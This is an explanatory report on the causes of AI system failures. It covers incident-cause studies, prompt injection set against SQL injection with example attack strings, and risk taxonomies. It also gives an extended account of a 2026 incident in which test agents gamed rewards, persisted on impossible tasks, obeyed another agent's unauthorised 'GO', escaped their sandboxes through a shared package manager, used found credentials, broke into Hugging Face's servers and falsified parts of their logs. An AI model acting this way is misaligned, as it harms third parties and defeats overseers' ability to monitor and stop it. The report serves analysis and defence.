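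Some of the decline came from how people used the product. Users were connecting more tools, and more sessions ran so long that the agent had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which made it less accurate. The team concluded that the cause was a combination of small problems and gradual changes in behaviour rather than a single bug, which is plausible for a product with so many changing parts.

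### Faults that any online service can have

Some failures of AI products come from ordinary software bugs rather than from the model's answers. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to an open-source library that let many requests share connections to a cache, a fast temporary store of user data. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. A change to OpenAI's server at 1 a.m. on 20 March greatly increased the number of cancellations. The bug may have exposed names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. A bank's website without AI could leak customers' details in the same way.

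Hardware failures are routine in large training runs because so many chips have to work together for weeks. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics chips (GPUs), roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most such failures stop the run, and engineers restart it from a saved copy. A chip that returns wrong numbers without stopping is more troublesome, because training could build its errors into the weights. Replacing the chip afterwards would not remove those errors, and the hardware fault would look like a model failure.

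A model file can contain harmful code. Pickle, a common Python format, can store instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may carry out those instructions when it loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 harmful models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, including one that could give an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. This kind of attack works before the model processes any input. Formats that store only numbers remove this risk, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

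Exposed servers are another ordinary weakness. Yang and colleagues note that small teams with little security experience often put AI servers on the internet without requiring a login. Strangers can then use the expensive chips, copy or poison models, or in some cases run their own programs on the machine. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and secret access keys. The fix was to close off public access, as it would be for any other database.

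### What the counts of causes leave out

Several studies have counted the causes of failures in AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents from three months on a large platform that runs AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) collected outage reports on 30 providers. The AIDA shares below cover disruptions of one to 24 hours at companies that train their own models.

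| Study | Stated causes |
|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Software that runs the model 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Infrastructure 27%, configuration 25%, code bugs 22%, customers' use 14%, operators' errors 13% |
| Wu | Upstream cloud services 27%, deployment or configuration 20%, overload 19%, software bugs 15%, network routing 14% |

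None of these lists has a category for behaviour that a model learned, so they can't show that such failures are rare. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but they assigned every incident to one of the five causes in the table. Engineers sometimes resolved an incident by advising a customer to reword a prompt that had produced unexpected content. That treats the customer as the cause, although another model might have produced the expected content from the original wording.

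The definition of an incident also affects which failures are counted. All 156 incidents in the study by Ranganathan and colleagues had an error code, such as the one a server returns when it fails to complete a request, but a flattering or invented answer normally arrives with a success code. Automatic monitoring also detects crashes more easily than bad answers. Suppose a service has 100 crashes and 100 episodes of bad answers, and records 90 of the crashes and 10 of the episodes. Crashes will make up 90% of its recorded failures, although they were half of all failures.

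Both teams found that their raters agreed almost perfectly, but this shows only that the raters applied the same rules. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues counted the one that came first in the written summary, while Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent. Chen and colleagues also included only incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause, which favours faults that engineers know how to explain.

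The public record is thinner, since Wu found that 95% of providers' status reports give no cause. If that holds for the 709 disruptions in the category above, the percentages rest on about 35 cases, and the leading cause accounts for nine or ten of them. Providers may also be more willing to name a supplier's failure than their own. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) also uses data from status pages. Report titles can mislead too. Anthropic's status page lists the three infrastructure bugs of 2025 as *Model output quality* (2025), so anyone who sorted incidents by title would count them as a model failure.

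Users' reports have a different bias. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source language models had reported, and traced the main difficulties to the computing environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. This is useful to someone installing such a model, but people probably report a program that won't start more often than a mediocre answer, since anyone who gets a mediocre answer can try another model.

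Early data on self-driving cars show almost the opposite. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report disengagements, in which the software hands back control or the human driver takes over. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements from more than a million miles of driving between 2014 and 2016. They used a program to match phrases in the companies' descriptions with types of fault, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine learning system.

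Part of the difference is real, because recognising a cyclist is harder than keeping a server running. But a test driver also watches the car continuously and takes over when it behaves badly, even if every program is running normally, whereas nobody watches every answer from a chatbot. The 64% figure depends on companies' own descriptions and their own reading of the reporting rule, and some entries name a circumstance, such as another road user's reckless behaviour, rather than a defect. It also includes decisions about how to drive, and engineers at the time wrote much of the software for those decisions by hand. The figure is a poor guide to today's cars, which rely far more on learning.

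Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* covers more than 80 operations, up to October 2024, in which its team attacked AI products. It reports what kinds of product the team tested and how often it looked for security flaws or harmful content, but not how many findings came from each cause. Four of its five case studies concern the model's training or bias, and one concerns the outdated video software. The team chose these cases to illustrate its lessons, so they can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. Even a full count would partly depend on what the team looked for. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and later searched increasingly for harmful content, so the share of findings about models could have risen even if the products had stayed the same.

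## Prompt injection and agent break-ins, which have both kinds of cause

Prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions, is hard to classify in studies that assign each failure a single cause. If a loan applicant hides the sentence "approve this loan" in a payslip and the bank's agent obeys, the weakness lies in what the model learned. But the size of the bank's loss depends on what the agent has permission to do, and permissions are among the oldest subjects in computer security.

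### A hole that programmers know how to close

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. Suppose the bank's staff look up loans by surname, and a programmer builds each query by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = '" + input + "'"`

For the surname Meier, the database receives this command and returns Meier's loans:

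`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Meier'`

Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` into the same field changes the command:

`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everyone's loans.

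The repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the input separately:

`run("SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = ?", [input])`

The database works out the structure of the command before it replaces the question mark with a value, so the value cannot change that structure. The same attack now makes the database search for a person whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1`, and it finds nobody. This defense works for every possible input, so an attacker gains nothing by trying other wordings.

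### Why a language model has no such repair

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers against treating prompt injection as the same problem as SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a language model has no separate categories for data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

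The loan agent's model receives the underwriter's instructions, the application and the text of the payslip as one sequence of tokens. A programmer can put markers around the payslip and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are also tokens, and the model follows them only to the extent that it has been trained to. The question mark in the SQL query works because a programmed component handles it the same way every time.

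Like Microsoft's red team, David C expects input checks and extra training only to lower the odds that an attack succeeds. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

Reducing the chance that each attack succeeds helps less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the bank's defences stop 99 attempts in 100, and each new wording is an independent attempt. Someone who tries 100 wordings then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, and someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance. A success rate for prompt injection therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had.

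Microsoft's red team expects layered defences to make prompt injection much less harmful, as they did with buffer overflows. David C is more pessimistic and groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, because in both cases engineers can enforce a separation between data and instructions. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare on websites. Language models have no equally safe default, so the comparison with buffer overflows is a reason to add layers of defence but not to expect a cure.

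### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone tricks into doing what they don't have permission to do themselves. For example, a reporting program at the bank might be able to write to any folder. A clerk who can't open the payroll folder could have the program save a report over the payroll file. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions instead of its own. A language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, because it can't reliably identify whose request it is carrying out.

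The bank should therefore assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and limit the damage. A rough formula separates the two parts of the problem:

expected loss = attempts × chance that the model obeys × loss each time it obeys

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 hostile applications a year and the model obeys 1% of them. If the agent can pay out 5,000 euros each time and the bank never recovers the money, it loses 50,000 euros a year. Better training that halves the chance of obeying would save 25,000 euros. If the bank instead lets the agent only recommend loans, and an employee catches eight of the ten bad recommendations, it would save 40,000 euros, even though the model is as easy to deceive as before.

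David C describes a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once the loan agent had opened an applicant's payslip, it could do only what the applicant could do, so it couldn't approve loans or read other people's files.

The rule is hard to apply to an agent whose job is to read such documents and then act on them. The bank could divide the work by having one model, without access to any tools, read the payslip and return only a monthly income. Ordinary code would then check that this is a plausible number and pass it to the next step. Hidden instructions could still make the model report 6,000 euros instead of 2,500, but they couldn't make it pay out money or send on a hidden message, because the code accepts only a number. The bank would lose some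 of the flexibility it bought the agent for, since a letter explaining an unusual income can't be reduced to a number.

Logging helps too, because attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an injection, and failed tool calls can reveal the early ones. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### What companies accept as a vulnerability

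Outside researchers often find such weaknesses before the vendor does, and need somewhere to report them. Piao and colleagues studied how 264 AI vendors, chosen from the market analyst Gartner's product lists, handle reports. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while 40% ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, although about half of the companies that provide models did.

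The policies that mention AI cover familiar security problems much more often than complaints about a model's behaviour. The counts below show how often they include or exclude each kind.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
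| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI might still cover a prompt injection that leaks customers' data. Only two vendors cited the lack of a patch as a reason for excluding a problem. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Google said it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may not be feasible.

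Some policies accept a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. This rule makes sense for a security team with limited time, but it makes whether a weakness counts depend on the model's permissions. A vendor could reject a report about a harmless chatbot, then face the same weakness after connecting the chatbot to a payment system. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most involved harmful content, which the policies often exclude.

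Public vulnerability databases have a similar difficulty with flaws that no patch removes. The best-known catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number and ties it to a product and its affected versions. A flaw can have a number before it has a patch, but the record is most useful when users can move to a safe version. If a vendor stops a prompt injection by removing a tool from its product, the database can record the product as fixed even though the model is still susceptible. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, describes types of weakness rather than flaws in particular products, so its entries don't depend on a patch. It already has an entry for confused deputies.

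### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access.

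METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of individual runs. The team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July, so the account of earlier and later events comes from the companies.

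#### Behaviour that training produced

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four learned causes of the incident: cheating for reward, refusing to give up, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the activity. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of it.

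Training had rewarded the cheating. In an earlier task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use didn't allow a break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The impossible tasks were a defect in the test, but an agent that stopped and reported them would have done no harm.

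The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises looking up solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general way to produce the flags. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR's explanation fits these facts better, and it implies that keeping the answers secret would probably not have prevented the attack. The behaviour METR describes also resembles the reward-seeking that researchers had measured in versions of o3.

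The agents' communication seems to have come from training in which they were supposed to cooperate. In the incident, it made them susceptible to something close to prompt injection. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one treated this as permission. It took an instruction from a source with no authority to give it, although that source was another agent rather than an outsider. Other agents running the same model refused to take part, and some called the attack unethical in their written reasoning.

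#### Isolation and credentials

None of this would have reached Hugging Face if the sandboxes had been properly separated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog. All the sandboxes shared it, and METR notes that it doesn't seem to be designed to keep users' activity apart. Artifactory could also reach the internet on the sandboxes' behalf. The agents could therefore use it to contact one another and, after exploiting previously unknown flaws in it, to get out of their sandboxes.

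Many of the test environments also shared a credential for Artifactory. OpenAI removed it from new runs in early July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access. On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset could make the company's servers run code while processing the data. Once inside, the agents collected more credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one shared credential carried full administrator rights. The agents ran code on 41 servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

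A human attacker could have exploited all of these weaknesses at Hugging Face, so they are general computing risks, which capable agents amplified. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. The decision to attack an uninvolved company to pass a test is a learned-system risk, since an ordinary testing program would have failed its task and stopped.

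#### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
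| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of what had happened. The records that monitors rely on also need protection. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

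OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. In later experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So even the behaviour that training had produced depended on the instructions and software as well as on the weights. But a low rate of misbehaviour is not enough when a company runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in this test, and a single agent started the message board. If one in 1,000 misbehaved, 20,000 agents would include about 20 that did.

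Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the logs, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers and reconstructed the events in hours.

### Recording every cause

Someone who has to record a single cause for the incident could defend either "model" or "security". The flaws in Artifactory would probably have stayed unused if the agents had given up on impossible tasks, and proper isolation would have kept the agents' cheating inside the sandboxes. Removing either cause might have prevented the whole attack, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100.

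A better rule for mixed incidents is to list every cause whose removal would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, and assign a repair to each. The following record applies this rule to this incident. OpenAI, Hugging Face or JFrog made or announced each repair except the third.

| Cause | Kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated to raise their scores | Learned behaviour | Reward how an agent does a task as well as the result |
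| Agents would not give up | Learned behaviour | Reward reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Some tasks were impossible | Test design | Find and remove them before running the test |
| Agents communicated without permission and obeyed one another | Learned behaviour | Train them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| All sandboxes shared one package manager | Isolation | Remove it from the sandboxes and restrict network access |
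| The package manager had unknown flaws | Software flaw | Install JFrog's patches |
| Agents found or shared working credentials | Credentials | Revoke them and stop sharing credentials between runs |
| Hugging Face's servers ran code from a dataset | Software flaw | Close the two routes that allowed it |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning | Monitoring | Require monitoring for capable models that use tools |
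| Early warnings did not stop the test | Response | Pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

Software repairs and changes to an agent's behaviour need different evidence before anyone marks them as finished. An engineer can confirm that a patched service rejects the old attack, and Willison reports that JFrog's release notes list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI's staff. An engineer can't confirm in the same way that an agent has stopped cheating. OpenAI stopped running the research model and the models derived from it, and locked away the weights. For their successors, the record should give the rate of misbehaviour, the number of runs used to measure it and the safeguards in use, and the entry should stay open if any of these later changes.

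## Recording risks with a taxonomy

People dealing with one incident need only a list of its causes and repairs. Anyone comparing hundreds of incidents, or checking whether a bank has overlooked a risk, also needs common categories. A taxonomy provides these categories and a rule for deciding what belongs in each.

The rule may sort risks by their cause, the mechanism that does the damage, the stage of the system's life, the harm, or the person responsible. Suppose the bank receives 100 complaints about leaked personal data. In 95 cases someone had left a database open, and in the other five a language model had repeated text it memorised during training. A taxonomy that sorts by harm puts all 100 under privacy. The bank might then tighten access to its databases and assume it had fixed every leak, because its records don't show that five came from a model's weights.

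Sorting by stage can hide the same thing. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an entry from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of flaws in machine learning. The entry concerns a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gives biased ratings to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was made. The entry assigns this flaw to the deployment stage. Somebody may have noticed it then, but the model presumably acquired the bias in training.

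Learned causes of risk are easier to see when a taxonomy sorts risks by component. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) marks eleven types of attack on a diagram of an AI system. The diagram shows which attacks target the training data or the model, and which target the application's inputs, its knowledge sources or the external systems connected to it. It covers only attacks, so it omits cases where a model learned the wrong goal without anyone's interference.

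### The main taxonomies

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted in two ways, by origin and by effect.

The causal scheme classifies risks by whether an AI system or a human caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. A programmer's bug and a fraudster's misuse can both count as human causes, distinguished by intent. But the scheme has no category for whether the behaviour was learned, so an assessor could choose "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" both for a wrong rule in an expert system and for a neural network's mistake.

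MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines each of the domain scheme's seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2 covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, software development tools and hardware, so it includes both an outdated video library and a poisoned model. Ordinary bugs that make a system unreliable fit best under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, which also covers distribution shift. Misuse by people has its own domain. The role of learning is clearest in 7.1, which covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, because its definition mentions reward hacking and models that learn the wrong goal.

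NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, is much narrower than the list of risks in NIST's Appendix B. The 2025 edition separates predictive from generative AI, then sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. It describes poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks in detail. It includes bugs and ordinary security flaws only where they help someone attack the learned part of a system, for example through a tampered supply chain. It covers misuse when someone gets around a generative model's restrictions. It excludes specification gaming because every entry requires an attacker.

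The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (such as unreliable output and loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs). Ordinary security flaws have no group of their own, although cyberattacks carried out with AI count as malicious use. The division is easy for a policymaker to follow, but it groups malfunctions that come from the weights with those that come from the code around them.

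Security teams more often use lists from two non-profit organisations, OWASP and MITRE. OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models mixes learned weaknesses, such as prompt injection, with familiar ones, such as insecure suppliers and careless handling of output. It covers bugs that create one of these weaknesses, but mostly leaves out misuse of a model that works as intended. MITRE's ATLAS follows an attacker's steps, from gathering information to doing damage. It includes ordinary flaws that let an attacker in, but not bugs that cause harm by accident.

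The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises both for limited coverage of the life cycle, of agents and of harmful content that can cause an attack or result from one. Cisco had a reason to stress these gaps because it was presenting its own framework. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which partly addresses the criticism about them.

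### The same three entries in different taxonomies

The bank wants to record three problems:

- **A biased loan score.** A former branch recorded loans as defaults after a single missed instalment. Most of its customers belonged to an ethnic minority. The regression uses postcodes, so it now rates people from that district as riskier than they are.
- **A leaked database.** An administrator left the loan files open to the internet, and an outsider copied them.
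- **An agent that exceeds its instructions.** The loan agent was told only to recommend loans but paid one out, using a permission the bank had forgotten to remove. Nobody had attacked it.

| Taxonomy | Biased loan score | Leaked database | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal scheme | AI or human; unintentional; before or after deployment | Human; intentional or unintentional; after deployment | AI; intentional or unintentional; after deployment |
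| MIT domain scheme | 1.1 unfair discrimination, or 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 2.1 loss of privacy, or 2.2 security vulnerabilities | 7.1 conflicting goals, or 7.3 lack of robustness |
| AVID | Ethics: bias | Security: software vulnerability or information leak | Performance: safety, at best |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No place | No place | No place |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside its scope, since a regression is not general-purpose AI | No place, unless the outsider used AI | Malfunction |
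| OWASP list for language models | No place | Sensitive information disclosure, if the application revealed the files | Excessive agency |

Some of these disagreements come from scope and matter little, since a catalogue of attacks is not meant to cover accidents. Cells that list alternatives are a bigger problem. Two assessors can agree on every fact about the loan score and still choose different subdomains, because 1.1 describes unequal treatment while 1.3 describes unequal accuracy and includes biased training data. For the agent, the causal scheme defines an intentional outcome as one expected from pursuing a goal, but does not specify whose goal counts. The payment may have been what the agent was aiming for, even though the bank did not expect it.

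The choice of label can also change how the problem gets fixed. OWASP's "excessive agency" points to the unnecessary permission, which the bank can remove in minutes. MIT's 7.1 points to what the agent learned, and correcting that may require retraining. Both causes are real, so a database that allows only one label per risk will leave one out.

A harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) excludes the open database more clearly. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, an AI harm under that taxonomy requires someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The open database fails the last condition because no AI system did anything. However, the condition doesn't separate learned from programmed behaviour, so harm caused by a wrong rule in an expert system would still meet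 it.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was based on MIT's domain scheme. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

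For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would have a mean severity of 3.15.

If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the highest means are 3.49 each for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 3.47 for concentration of power and 3.44 for false information. Vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves are outside the top five, both in this ranking and when experts name the three risks that concern them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first on that second question, with 26.8%.

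The experts may still have thought securing AI was important. Security vulnerabilities range from a minor leak to the takeover of a critical system, so their average was likely to be lower than that of weapons and cyberattacks, a category whose definition includes "mass harm". The categories also overlap. The behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face falls under four of the 24 subdomains, because they showed dangerous capabilities, exploited vulnerabilities, pursued goals nobody had given them and cooperated without permission.

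Small differences in the ranking are even less informative, because experts rated severity only in areas they said they knew, which left between 34 and 163 people eligible to rate each risk. The five highest mean ratings are also within 0.05 of one another. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

The written comments show a disagreement that does not appear in the scores. Most of the panel held model developers primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One expert objected: "The model is not where the vulnerability is - it is in the AI system." They argued that no system is expected to secure itself, so whoever deploys a model has to manage its weaknesses. Another thought that only safeguards outside the model could remedy its failure to tell an administrator's prompts from a user's.

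The first expert is right about the open database and the forgotten permission. Prompt injection is a harder case because its weakness and its best protection are in different places. A record therefore has to show where a weakness is separately from who should contain it. A third expert similarly distinguished the users who suffer when someone attacks an AI system from the developers and deployers who are exposed to the attack.

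### Where the counts go wrong

Double counting is the simplest problem. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near-harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. That averages about four reports per incident, though a famous case can have many more. Different frameworks also often describe the same danger, so the MIT repository's 1,725 entries represent fewer than 1,725 separate dangers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories, but these additions don't mean that AI became more dangerous.

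Listing causes alongside harms creates another kind of double counting. Competitive dynamics, the pressure to release systems quickly, is on the same list as loss of privacy and fraud. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery tells Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company skips a security test to beat a rival and customer data then leaks, the leak could count under competitive dynamics, security vulnerabilities and loss of privacy.

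The total risk across such categories depends on how the risks are related. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 described the same catastrophe, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a combined probability, because the panel never estimated one and the outcomes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to two categories, although according to their supplement the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive.

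A long list of risks can also leave too little evidence for each one. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,200 incidents to define 29 groups of vulnerabilities and over 120 types of failure. If each incident counts once, that averages about ten incidents per type, and chance alone could easily move a count of ten up or down by three. The counts also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble.

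CORTEX multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for factors such as regulation and place of use, and simulates how the score might vary. Muhammad and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a score, since engineers can't use existing frameworks to judge whether a chatbot's invented answers are more dangerous than a recommender system whose data have shifted. A simulation can show how much the score depends on uncertain inputs, but it can't supply the missing data on how often failures occur. Data are even scarcer in AVID, whose public site showed ten reports for a taxonomy with more than 30 subcategories.

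Some harms have no technical category because nothing in the system is defective. A fraudster might ask a language model for an ordinary letter confirming a salary, then send it to the bank under an employer's name. Neither the model nor the bank's software has a flaw. An employee might also approve every recommendation from the loan agent without reading it. MIT's scheme covers both cases, under fraud and overreliance, but someone using a taxonomy of defects would have to invent a fault in the model or leave the case out.

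### A record with separate fields for cause and harm

The bank can avoid most of these problems by keeping one record for each event, with separate fields for cause and harm. The format below is a suggestion rather than a standard. It extends the list of causes and repairs used for the Hugging Face incident, and the three-question test determines the kind of risk.

| Field | Biased loan score | Leaked database | Agent |
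|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Regression overestimates the risk of applicants from one district | Outsider copies loan files | Agent pays out a loan |
| Harm and who suffers it | Applicants are wrongly refused credit | Applicants lose privacy | Bank may lose money |
| Causes, each with its location | Wrong default labels (training data); use of postcodes (choice of inputs) | No access control (configuration); theft (human act) | Learned behaviour (weights); unnecessary permission (configuration) |
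| Kind of risk | Learning-specific | General | Amplified |
| When it arose and when someone noticed | Before fitting; after complaints | During set-up; after the theft | Training and set-up; after the payment |
| Repair and who makes it | Correct the labels and refit (analysts) | Close access (administrator) | Remove the permission (bank); retrain (model supplier) |
| Evidence and confidence | Audit of old loans; high | Server logs; high | Agent's logs; medium for the learned cause |

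The harm field lists the people affected because they are often not the system's users. One Delphi expert gave the example of a person refused a loan because a bank used a biased system. For the fraudulent letter, the cause would be a human act, with no defective component. If an event has several causes, each gets its own line under the same event number, and all press reports about the event go under that number too. Totals by cause may then exceed the number of events, so the bank should publish both figures.

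Existing taxonomy labels can go in an optional field, as long as they include the taxonomy's version. Fraud is 4.2 on the MIT repository's website but 4.3 in the Delphi study, where 4.2 is weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Incident Database still describes MIT's scheme as having 23 domains, although the scheme now has 24 subdomains.

More fields would allow finer analysis, but people often leave them empty. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for the harm, the technology and the technical failure, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of its reports contain only basic facts, such as the date, the system and the parties involved. One of the database's optional schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets the recorder give a confidence level and quote the passage that supports a suspected cause. The bank should also accept "unknown" as a cause, because recorders forced to choose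 one will sometimes guess, and nobody can later tell those guesses from findings.

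## Dividing the research between AI safety, security and software engineering

Some of the causes in the bank's records have no known fix. An administrator can close an open database in minutes, but nobody can yet predict what the bank's loan agent will do in a situation that no tester has tried. A funding body with separate programmes for AI safety, computer security and software engineering has to decide which one should fund research on predicting such behaviour. The choice affects who applies, who reviews the proposals and what counts as success.

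### Sorting problems by how much of the solution exists

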